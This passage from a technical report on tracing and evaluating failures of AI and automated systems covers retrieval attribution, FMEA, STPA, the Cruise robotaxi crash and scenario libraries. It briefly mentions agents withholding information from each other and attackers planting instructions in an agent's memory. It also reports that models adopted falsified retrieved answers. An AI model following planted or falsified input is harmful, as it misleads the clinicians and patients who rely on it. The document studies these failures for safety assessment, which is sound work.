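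Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked source with a grey box and asked four models the questions again. When the input also contained a copy, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Covering all the copies as well reduced this to 20% to 53%. So a test that removed only one source would have missed a dependence on the fact for about half of the correct answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model) and chosen to include copies, but the effect appeared even in GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent commercial model.

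Removing one passage shows only whether that passage was necessary, while removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither shows which copy the model read, though the three questions are easy to confuse. In the rash example, giving B half the credit doesn't mean that the assistant took half its answer from B.

The same failure occurs with components other than documents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of AI agents in which each agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing, because its clone does the work, so leave-one-out gives every agent zero credit.

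### Attribution with many documents

Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of documents. Five documents need 32 runs and twenty need more than a million, so the method is feasible only for small numbers of documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out.

A cheaper method comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It removes random subsets of the retrieved sentences and records the probability $f(v)$ that the model would still give its original answer, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 if not. It then fits a linear model,

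$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

and uses each weight $w_i$ as the sentence's score. A penalty sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on small models, and its cost grows with the number of runs, so size alone shouldn't prevent its use on larger ones. But it needs the probability of a given answer, which is grey-box access, and a hospital can use it only if the developer's interface returns those probabilities.

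When Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite to inputs that contained copies of a source, the marked source received about a third of the score it would have had as the only source. All the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does. Splitting the credit is reasonable, but ten identical guidelines would then get a tenth each, and a report that listed only sources with at least 20% of the credit would omit all of them.

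*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation further. It uses a language model to break the answer into key points and score how well each document supports them, then calculates the Shapley values from those scores without rerunning the original model. On one dataset, methods based on random sampling needed 15 to 20 times as many tokens for comparable accuracy. However, a document can support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution based on support corroborative, to distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the answer. In the rash example, a corroborative method would credit both guidelines even if the assistant relied only on its training.

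The hospital may want the corroborative kind when it revises a guideline, because it has to find every document that still contains the old advice, whether or not the assistant has used it yet. An automatic search will miss some. Yuan and colleagues' copy finder found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged did have copies.

### Stored and retrieved knowledge

The tester can run the assistant without documents to check whether it can answer from its training alone. If the label stays the same, the training is sufficient for that message, though the model may still have used the documents when it had them.

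A careless version of this test exaggerates the role of training, because answers drawn from elsewhere in the input can be mistaken for stored knowledge. Yuan and colleagues covered what they believed was the only source of a fact, and GPT-6.1 Sol still answered a third of these questions correctly. When they excluded the questions it could answer without any document, the share fell only to 28%. In 14 of the 19 remaining cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere in the input.

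A conflict between what the model learned in training and what the search returns is more worrying. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered the answers in reference texts on drug doses and other subjects, then gave the texts to six leading models of the time. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one in the text more than 60% of the time. They did so less often if the false answer was wildly wrong or if they had been confident in their own. Newer models may behave differently, but an out-of-date guideline is seldom wildly wrong, so the result is a good reason to run the experiment.

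The hospital can do this by taking, say, 100 messages and changing the advice in each retrieved guideline from "same day" to "within two weeks". Labels that change to match depend on the guideline, and the rest depend on something else. An assistant that always follows the retrieved text will repeat any errors in it, but one that never does can't be updated by revising a guideline. For most purposes, the hospital should probably prefer an assistant that follows the text and tells the nurse when it conflicts with the assistant's other knowledge.

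### Tracing an answer to training data

The strict test of whether an answer depends on a training example is to retrain the model without that example. A hospital can do this with its fine-tuning data. For example, it could remove the callback numbers from its archive, repeat the fine-tuning and see which labels change. Retraining a large language model once for each of its training documents is infeasible, so researchers instead estimate the effect of removing a document.

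In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, for this purpose. If $L(z)$ is the model's loss on a training example $z$, and $L(t)$ its loss on the answer under examination, then the effect on $L(t)$ of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training is approximately

$$I(z, t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A strongly negative value means that training on $z$ made the answer more likely. $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to estimate influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method requires the weights, the gradients and the training data, so in practice only developers and people they give access to can use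 it.

Influence estimates have the same weakness as leave-one-out. A fact about blood clots may appear in thousands of training documents, so removing any one of them would barely change the model's answer.

Searching for matching text is much simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds passages in the training data that contain the same words. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a particular document, but not that it did. The search also misses documents whose content the model has reworded. This service is possible because the institute publishes its training data. For a closed model, the hospital can only ask the developer to run a search.

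### Components and cascades

An answer can also change because somebody has replaced a component, perhaps without telling the hospital. The hospital therefore needs an inventory, similar to the "bill of materials" that software engineers keep for programs:

| Component | Who controls it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Developer | Exact version, and whether the developer can change it without notice |
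| Guidelines | Hospital | Edition, date of review, and any other documents with the same advice |
| Search index | Software vendor | Version of the ranking method, date of the last rebuild |
| Drug database | Outside publisher | Release number, format of names and warnings |
| Instructions and parser | Hospital | Version, author of the last change |

Keeping such a list is no harder for a large model than for a small one. The list records what an answer *could* depend on. To find out whether it does, the hospital has to run the same messages with the old and new versions, which is possible only if the supplier keeps the old one available.

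A change in one component may affect the label through several others. Suppose the drug database switches from brand names to generic names. The assistant then finds no entry for the brand name in a patient's message and passes no warning to the model. The model treats the lack of a warning as evidence of safety and labels the message routine. The nurse therefore opens it last, even though every supplier can truthfully report that its own component works.

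Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of process a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that she is feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. They argue that auditors tend to examine either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, and so miss what happens between the two. Each company can usually see only the components it manages, and an open model doesn't solve this because the software around it may still be closed. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often cascades cause harm.

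Testing one update at a time can miss a cascade for much the same reason that leave-one-out misses a duplicated guideline. The parser failure described in the first section could arise this way. A new model writes "urgent (same day)", which the old parser reads correctly. A new parser accepts only "urgent", which is all the old model writes for urgent messages. Each update passes its tests alone, but with both in place, the system treats urgent messages as routine.

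Five components that each have an old and a new version can be combined in 32 ways. The hospital plans to use only one combination, so it should test that exact one rather than all 32. If that combination fails, the hospital can use the inventory to undo the updates one at a time.

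## Failure modes and how to trace their causes

Undoing updates one at a time works only for failures that an update caused. More often, an urgent message turns up in the routine pile and somebody has to work out why. Safety engineers use separate words for the stages of such an event, most of which other people call "errors".

### From fault to hazard

A woman writes from her father's account: "Dad has been muddled since breakfast and his words are coming out wrong." These are signs of a stroke, which doctors treat best within a few hours. The assistant labels the message routine. Its fine-tuning data contained few messages from relatives, and most of those were about appointments.

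*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. Here, the failure occurs when the urgent message reaches the nurse's inbox marked routine. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a higher internal score for "routine" than for "urgent". The *fault* is the cause of the error, here the gap in the training data. The *failure mode* is the form the failure takes, here "urgent message labelled routine".

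The Finnish research institute VTT (2023) describes a *hazard* as a state that comes before a loss and that designers want to prevent. The hazard here is that a man may be having a stroke and no clinician knows.

Each stage can occur without the next. The fault stays dormant until a relative writes about an emergency. The error has no effect if a separate rule moves every message about confused speech to the top. The failure does no harm if the nurse happens to read the routine pile early.

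Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so naming one takes some judgement. The hospital might blame the training data, or itself for never listing relatives' messages among the inputs the assistant had to handle. Whether something is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, a component's failure can be a fault in the system that contains it.

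The parser that can't read "urgent (same day)" causes the same failure mode through a different fault. A nurse who sees only the label can't tell whether the model or the parser went wrong, but anyone who can read the model's text will know within a minute.

### Why learned components fail differently

Pumps wear out at unpredictable times. If two pumps each break down independently on one day in 1,000, both will break down on the same day about once in a million days. A second copy of the assistant doesn't give this protection, because it tends to mislabel the same messages as the first. Engineers call errors like this mislabeling systematic failures, because they come from the design and recur whenever an input triggers them.

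Ordinary software also fails systematically, but a programmer can usually find the faulty line and work out which inputs reach it. For a learned component, nobody knows exactly which inputs cause the failure.

Language models' outputs are partly random, which makes their failures look more like the random failures of worn hardware than they are. Running the assistant three times and taking the majority label cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10% on a message it usually labels correctly, but raises it from 80% to about 90% on a message it usually gets wrong.

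The overall failure rate therefore depends on which messages arrive. If $w_g$ is the share of urgent messages that come from group $g$, and $r_g$ is the share of those that the assistant misses, the overall miss rate is

$$r = \sum_g w_g r_g.$$

Suppose the assistant misses 25% of urgent messages from relatives and 3.6% of urgent messages from everyone else. If relatives write one in 15 of the urgent messages, it misses 5% overall. Then the hospital opens a dementia clinic, relatives start writing one in four of the urgent messages, and the overall miss rate rises to 9%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

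### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, analysts ask how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. A short version for the assistant might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detectable signal | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message from a relative labelled routine | Few such messages in the training data | Patient waits until the next day | None in a single case; nurses correct relatives' messages more often than others | Nurse reads all messages written for someone else |
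| "Urgent" in the model's text becomes "routine" in the inbox | Parser can't read the wording | Patient waits until the next day | Text and label disagree | Treat unreadable labels as urgent |
| Advice from an old guideline | Search index still holds a replaced edition | Drug reaction waits | Edition date of the retrieved passage | Delete old editions when new ones arrive |
| Harmless messages labelled urgent | New model version is more cautious | Emergencies wait behind them | Share of urgent labels jumps | Compare versions on old messages before switching |
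| No label | Supplier's service is down | Inbox is unsorted | Count of unlabelled messages | More nurses, reading in order of arrival |

The table's usefulness depends on which failures the analysts can think of. "The model gives a wrong label" applies to any classifier, so it is not a helpful entry. The entry about relatives is useful because it identifies the messages at risk, but someone has to discover that group before it can go in the table.

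Many companies also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is *hard* to notice. They multiply the three scores and deal with the failures that have the highest products first. The parser failure might get 9 for severity because it could kill someone, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 2 for detectability because a simple check catches it, which gives 9×2×2 = 36. A failure that delays repeat prescriptions by a day might get 3×4×4 = 48, so the hospital would work on late prescriptions before a potentially fatal failure.

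The scores are ordinal: they give only an order. A failure that scores 4 for occurrence happens more often than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as often. If the hospital renamed severity 9 as severity 20, the failures would keep the same order of severity, yet the parser failure would now score 80 and rank first. A ranking that depends on the names of the categories isn't very useful. Multiplication makes sense for real quantities, such as failures per year and harm per failure. In 2019 the car industry's FMEA handbook replaced the product of the scores with a table that gives most weight to severity.

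### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, analysts start with a loss, such as "nobody sees a stroke patient in time", and work backwards through the events that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. If the causes under an AND gate are independent, the probability that they all occur is the product of their individual probabilities.

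In the assistant's fault tree, a late response to a stroke might require a wrong label AND a nurse who doesn't catch it. Suppose the assistant mislabels 5% of urgent messages, and nurses who read messages in order of arrival overlook 10% of emergencies. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5%. But a wrong label also sends the message to the bottom of the inbox, where the nurse may fail to reach it in time in 60% of cases. The true figure is then 3%, six times as high. The tree's structure is correct, but the multiplication treats the nurse as an independent safeguard even though the assistant's labels determine what she reads first.

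The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes a broader objection to FMEA and fault trees. Both methods assume that accidents come from failures, and that one can study the parts separately and combine the results. They also require failures to follow a probability distribution, and those of software and people don't. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected behaviour, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

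Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Investigators traced accidents involving software to the requirements themselves, which overlooked a hazard or handled it badly.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats safety as a control problem. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls what, list the unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that would lead to them. Thomas (2024) analyses the Mars lander this way. The unsafe action was shutting off the thrusters while the spacecraft was still in the air, which happened because the "process model" incorrectly represented it as already on the ground.

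A control action can be unsafe in several ways, which Thomas (2020) sets out as columns of a table. Applied to the label "urgent", they give:

- **Missing when needed:** the stroke message has no urgent label.
- **Given when it causes a hazard:** labels on harmless messages push an emergency down the inbox.
- **Too late:** the label appears after the nurse's shift.
- **Stopped too soon:** a patient with chest pain writes again to say he feels a little better, and the new label replaces the old one.

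The last of these isn't in the FMEA table, and it can happen without any component failing. The model correctly classifies the second message as calmer, and the inbox correctly shows the latest label.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so their claim deserves some caution. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite separate work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards.

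But STPA doesn't produce failure rates, and it can't identify which wordings the model will misread. "The assistant treats a stroke as minor confusion" is a useful scenario for a hospital to list, but someone still has to find the messages that cause it.

### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, a standard used by car makers, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Low sun, for example, might be the triggering condition for a camera that can't cope with glare. In the assistant's failure, the insufficiency is poor handling of second-hand accounts, and the triggering condition is a relative reporting an emergency.

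Analysts start from the intended function and the conditions of use, and produce pairs of weaknesses and triggers that engineers can test. This method suits learned components better than a search for broken parts. It misses triggers that nobody has thought of, and a system that accepts free text may have a great many of these.

### Finding the groups that fail

Test data can reveal some of those triggers. The easiest method is to split the results by facts the hospital already records, such as age, language, clinic and sender. But the groups that matter may have no label in the data. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one, who most need a diagnosis. The dataset didn't record drains, so the researchers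 had to label them.

Software can suggest groups that nobody has labelled. A typical method turns each message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages lie close together, then looks for clusters with many errors. A person or a language model then describes what the messages in each cluster have in common. Domino, a 2022 system of this kind for images and other data, recovered 36% of 1,235 groups that its developers had set up as a test. That was better than earlier methods, but it still missed most of them, so finding no bad group is weak evidence that none exists.

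Searching through many groups also produces false leads. Suppose the assistant misses 30 of 600 urgent messages, or 5%, and in one clinic it misses 2 of 8. If the clinic were no different from the rest, a result at least that bad would occur about 6% of the time, so a search through 200 groups of that size should find about 11 such results by chance. The assistant also misses 10 of the 40 messages written by relatives. That is also a 25% miss rate, but chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about once in 50,000 times. The hospital should look for groups in one half of its data and check them in the other half, although a group of eight messages would leave very few in each half.

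### Failure taxonomies for agents

Clustering works on inputs, but when a system takes many steps, people also want to sort failures by what went wrong along the way. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents. They read more than 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, made notes on each failure, and grouped the notes into 14 failure modes. Some concern the system's design, such as an agent ignoring its assigned role. Others include agents withholding information from each other and teams stopping without checking their work.

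To check the definitions, three annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and tried again on new traces. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, and a language model that applied the finished list agreed with people at 0.77. These are good scores, but they show only that people who helped write the definitions can apply them consistently, not that the list is complete. The traces came mostly from programming and mathematics, so a hospital would probably need its own categories. Microsoft's AI red team based another 2025 list on its experience of attacking the company's products. That list includes failures that ordinary logs would seldom contain, such as an attacker planting instructions in an agent's memory.

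Naming the kind of failure is much easier than finding the step that caused it. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step where a correction would have turned failure into success. The best automatic method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator still has to correct the suspected step and rerun everything after it to confirm that it caused the failure.

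### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi's operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

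| Seconds from impact | On the street | In the car's records |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | Pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane against the signal | Tracks her as a pedestrian, predicts that she will be clear in time, keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her in the next lane at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | Classifies and tracks her only intermittently; no braking |
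| −0.25 | Taxi is about to brake and steer right | Sends both commands because of "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second | Selects a pullover instead of an emergency stop |
| 1.83 to 5.8 | Taxi drags her at up to 7.7 mph | Briefly detects her legs, but never classifies or tracks them |
| 5.8 to 8.8 | Taxi slows and stops | Wheel speeds disagree, which triggers a stop |

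A street camera could have recorded the events in the middle column, but someone with only that footage might wrongly blame failed brakes, sensors that never detected the woman, or a remote operator who told the taxi to drive on. Exponent found no hardware failure, the taxi had been tracking her since 38 seconds before the impact, and the operators connected after it had started to move again.

Exponent traced the dragging to the false record of a side impact. Just before the collision, the taxi's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping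 place. In a fault tree, the false side impact and the bad map label would meet at an AND gate, because the taxi would probably have stayed where it was if either had been right.

The taxi dragged the woman because its software was wrong about her position. The software had also failed to classify her as a person, but Exponent rejected this as the cause because, after a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Investigators couldn't have ruled it out from a full recording of the taxi's classifications without also knowing that rule.

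The most useful evidence for why the Cruise taxi dragged the woman was the data its components had passed to one another, together with the design documents. Nobody had to examine individual neurons. Video was a poor substitute, even when it came from the taxi's own cameras. Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. Nearly three hours before staff received the full 45-second video, a company engineer worked out from the technical data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. The full video shows her legs, but not how the software interpreted them.

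Exponent's account of the first impact is less convincing. It says the taxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Yet Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a taxi that waited for her to land had no time to spare, while one that reacted when the Nissan hit her had about 2.1 seconds. The software compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the taxi's own path but did not check whether the two might hit each other, which looks more like a missing requirement than a perception failure.

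In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the first impact was avoidable. He notes that the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone in time. He also recommends treating the published findings as the most favourable picture of Cruise, which supplied the data Exponent used.

Koopman argues that the absence of any hardware or software fault shows why engineers must look for functional insufficiencies. (The map label was a fault in Avižienis and colleagues' broader sense.) His remedy resembles the result of an STPA in which the unsafe control action is "drive while someone may be under the car". The position of every pedestrian should be known before the car moves, and after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff. The remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi had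 waited only about a twentieth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver on board could also have prevented the dragging.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said the problem was triggered by a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision, but NHTSA had opened its investigation into the wider question of whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025, by which time Cruise had gone out of business and its software was no longer in use on public roads.

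## How scenario libraries are built

An exact replay of the Cruise collision would be a weak test, because software that handles a pedestrian landing 21.5 feet ahead may still fail at 15 feet or in heavy rain. Engineers therefore need families of similar situations. A scenario library stores these families in a structured, versioned form, with their parameters, sources and pass criteria.

Scenario libraries are most developed for automated driving, mainly because test driving alone takes too long. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed scenarios as an alternative to proving safety by distance driven, which they considered uneconomic for highly automated cars. Libraries also help with white-box evaluation, because testers need cases that differ in one detail to find out what an output depends on.

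### Operating conditions

The system's operational design domain determines what belongs in its library. ISO 34503 (2023) sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions, with static and dynamic attributes, that a manufacturer can use to define this domain. A motorway pilot might have the domain "motorways with a central barrier, up to 110 km/h, on dry or wet roads but not in snow". The library should also test the edges of the domain, since snow can start halfway through a journey.

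A scenario describes how one situation within these conditions unfolds. ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) defines it as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the car, its surroundings and everyone else on the road.

### A cut-in at three levels

Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels, because the experts who look for hazards need ordinary language and simulators need numbers. In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car. With invented numbers, the levels look like this:

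| Level | The cut-in | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead | Discussing hazards |
| Logical | Gap 5–50 m; speed difference 2–20 m/s; available braking 3.5–8 m/s² | Writing technical requirements |
| Concrete | Gap 20 m; speed difference 10 m/s; available braking 6 m/s² | Running a test |

The automated car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the other car keeps a steady speed, and a wet road reduces the available braking. If the speed difference is $u$, the braking is $a$ and the automated car takes a time $\tau$ to react, the smallest gap at which braking alone prevents a collision is

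$$d_{\min} = u\tau + \frac{u^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of half a second, the car in the concrete case needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m. The gap is 20 m, so the car should avoid a collision with 6.7 m to spare.

People don't always mean the same thing by "concrete". *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix every vehicle's trajectory from those that only give each attribute a value. The cut-in above only gives values, so one simulator might move the other car across in two seconds and another in five, and both runs could count as the same test.

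### Where scenarios come from

Experts usually build scenarios by combining terms from a vocabulary of roads, vehicles and manoeuvres. Menzel and colleagues point out that the vocabulary depends on the system, since a motorway pilot needs terms for the weather and a parking-garage pilot may not. ISO 34502 (2022), which covers only limited-access highways, recommends looking for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Any scenario with a risk factor is "critical", but it is "hazardous" only if harm will follow unless something other than the automated system prevents it. For example, a close cut-in on a wet road is critical for every car, but hazardous only for cars whose automated system can't handle it.

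Crash records add situations that have hurt people. But most of these crashes involve human drivers, some of whom were drunk or asleep, and an automated car may crash for different reasons. Investigations of automated cars' failures, like the one at Cruise, are more relevant but much rarer.

Recordings of ordinary driving show what happens on the road and how often. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how analysts extract concrete scenarios from a recorded drive and assign each to a logical scenario, creating a new one if none fits. A recorded cut-in with a gap of 4 m would fall outside the range in the table, showing that the range is too narrow.

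Recordings become less realistic when engineers replay them with a different car, because the other drivers on the road were reacting to the car that made the recording. If the automated car brakes earlier than that car did, the recorded drivers don't respond.

Software can also generate variants by changing the values or combining scenarios. ISO 34502 includes an annex on using random testing to find unknown critical scenarios. The randomness needs constraints, or the generator will produce impossible scenarios, such as a car that changes lanes in a tenth of a second. But the constraints and parameters cover only what their designers thought of, and varying the three numbers in the cut-in will never produce a lorry that sheds its load. Recordings and incidents after deployment are more likely to reveal situations nobody has imagined.

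### What an entry contains

A library entry for the cut-in might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Cut-in 14, version 3 |
| Source | Fleet recordings; range of gaps extended after a crash |
| Tags | Motorway, cut-in, slower vehicle, wet or dry road |
| Parameters | The three ranges, with how often each value occurs |
| Objective | Show that the car avoids preventable collisions |
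| Pass criteria | No collision if the gap is at least the required minimum; other car tracked before it crosses the lane line |

Scenario tags let a tester find every scenario that fits a given operational design domain. ISO 34504 (2024) describes how to categorise scenarios with these tags. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a scenario becomes a test case once it has pass criteria. ISO 34505 (2025) also requires a test case to have an identifier, a test objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results.

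Pass criteria are harder to write than the rest of the entry. "No collision" is too strict for the cut-in scenario. Ten evenly spaced values from each of the scenario's three ranges give 1,000 combinations, and about a third of these end in a collision even if the car brakes fully after half a second.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) quotes a UN regulation that requires automated cars to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Whether a collision is preventable depends on who is driving. In the concrete case, a human who takes one second to react needs 18.3 m to stop, while the automated car needs 13.3 m. If the gap is 20 m, both could stop in time, so a collision is clearly a failure. If it is 10 m, neither could. At 15 m, only the automated car could, so the library has to specify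 whether "preventable" means preventable by the human or by the automated car.

European rules use a competent and careful human driver as the standard. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to quantify that standard, in which expert assessors rate how well people drive. So far it has produced a proof of concept for keeping distance on motorways.

This is a white-box test because it requires the car to track the other car, though checking this takes only component logs, without access to weights. Without this requirement, a car could pass by luck, for example if it avoided the collision because it was slowing down for a bend. A similar requirement for the pedestrian's recorded position could have revealed the Cruise taxi's fault even in a run that ended harmlessly.

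Libraries also need file formats that different simulators can read. The most widely used come from ASAM, an association of companies that develop and test vehicles. OpenDRIVE describes roads and lanes, and ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO® XML* (2026) describes how vehicles and pedestrians move. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a separate language for describing scenarios. ASAM once numbered the two OpenSCENARIO standards as versions 1 and 2, and its *Backward compatibility* explains that it separated them to prevent confusion because they are incompatible. Buyers therefore need to know which of the two a vendor supports.

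### Choosing which cases to run

A simulator can run the 1,000 cut-ins fairly quickly. But ten parameters with ten values each would give 10 billion cases, which would take 317 years at one second per case. Testers therefore need a way to choose which cases to run.

Pairwise testing covers every pair of values instead of every combination. The cut-in has 300 such pairs and each test includes three of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and 100 are enough. With ten parameters, fewer than 200 tests would be enough. Random testing draws cases from the list. Criticality-guided search uses earlier results to choose the next case, usually by moving towards smaller safety margins. For instance, a tester can find the shortest safe gap for a given speed difference and braking by testing the middle of the range and repeatedly halving it. This takes at most four runs instead of ten.

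The methods find different faults. One fault might appear only at a particular gap and speed difference, and so in 10 of the 1,000 cases. Another might also need a particular level of braking, and so appear in only one case.

| Method | Runs | Chance of finding the 10-case fault | Chance of finding the 1-case fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise | 100 | 100% | 10% |
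| Random | 100 | 65% | 10% |
| Criticality-guided | Up to 400 | High near the limit of safe braking, low elsewhere | The same |

Even the exhaustive method covers only the chosen values, so it could miss a fault at a gap of 22 m. Guided search relies on longer gaps being safer. If the car's sensors lose track of vehicles about 40 m away but the car passes the test at 25 m, the search will move on to shorter gaps and never test 40 m. A mixture of methods is probably best. Op den Camp and de Gelder also recommend including common scenarios alongside difficult ones, to show how the system performs across its whole domain.

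A search for failures will also find the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated tyres grip too little on wet roads, the search will return many wet-road crashes that couldn't happen. *Research on Construction Method and Application of Autonomous Driving Test Scenario Database* (2020) deals with this by using simulation to select dangerous scenarios, then repeating them on a proving ground. That catches false crashes, but if the simulated tyres grip too well, scenarios that would cause real crashes will pass in simulation and won't be repeated. Testers should repeat some of the passed scenarios on the proving ground too.

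### Weighting the results by exposure

A good library has far more dangerous situations than the road does, so its overall pass rate says little about how often the car will fail. To estimate that, one has to weight each class of scenario by its exposure, the share of real situations that belong to it, in the same way as for the assistant's miss rates on different groups of messages. With invented figures for the cut-in:

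| Class of cut-in | Exposure | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Close | 4.9% | 0.002 | 0.000098 |
| Close, fast and on a wet road | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.000200 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.000393** |

The car fails in about 39 of every 100,000 cut-ins, and half of those failures come from the rarest class, which makes up one in 1,000 cut-ins. Eliminating failures in ordinary cut-ins would remove about a quarter of all failures, roughly the same as halving the failure rate in the rarest class. A tester who ran equal numbers from each class without accounting for how often each occurs would report a failure rate of 6.7%, about 170 times the actual rate.

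The failure rate in the rarest class is fairly easy to measure because the car fails there so often. With 400 runs, the estimate would be within about 4 percentage points of the true 20%. The exposure is much less certain. We would expect only ten cut-ins of this class in 10,000 recorded cut-ins, and a count of ten is compatible with a true figure from about 5 to 18. The overall failure rate could therefore be between 0.0003 and 0.00055. More simulation wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it can't measure how often these cut-ins happen on the road.

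Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply by the harm a crash would cause, then add up the results over all the scenarios in the operational design domain. A regulator can compare the resulting risk estimate with the risk of human driving. If crashes in the rarest class did five times as much harm as other crashes, that class would account for 84% of the risk.

The calculation leaves out any class that isn't in the library. If a missing class made up one in 10,000 cut-ins and the car always failed in it, the true failure rate would rise by a quarter, but the estimate would not change.

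### Measuring coverage

Testers would like to know when they have tested enough. Menzel and colleagues note that the usual ways of sampling values don't come with a meaningful measure of coverage. There are several candidates:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Share of the logical scenario's range with at least one test | Parameters that nobody included |
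| Exposure | Share of real driving that matches a scenario in the library | Rare situations |
| Known hazards | Share of listed hazards with at least one test | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Internal activation | Share of the network's neurons that the tests activate | Whether the activated neurons do the right thing |

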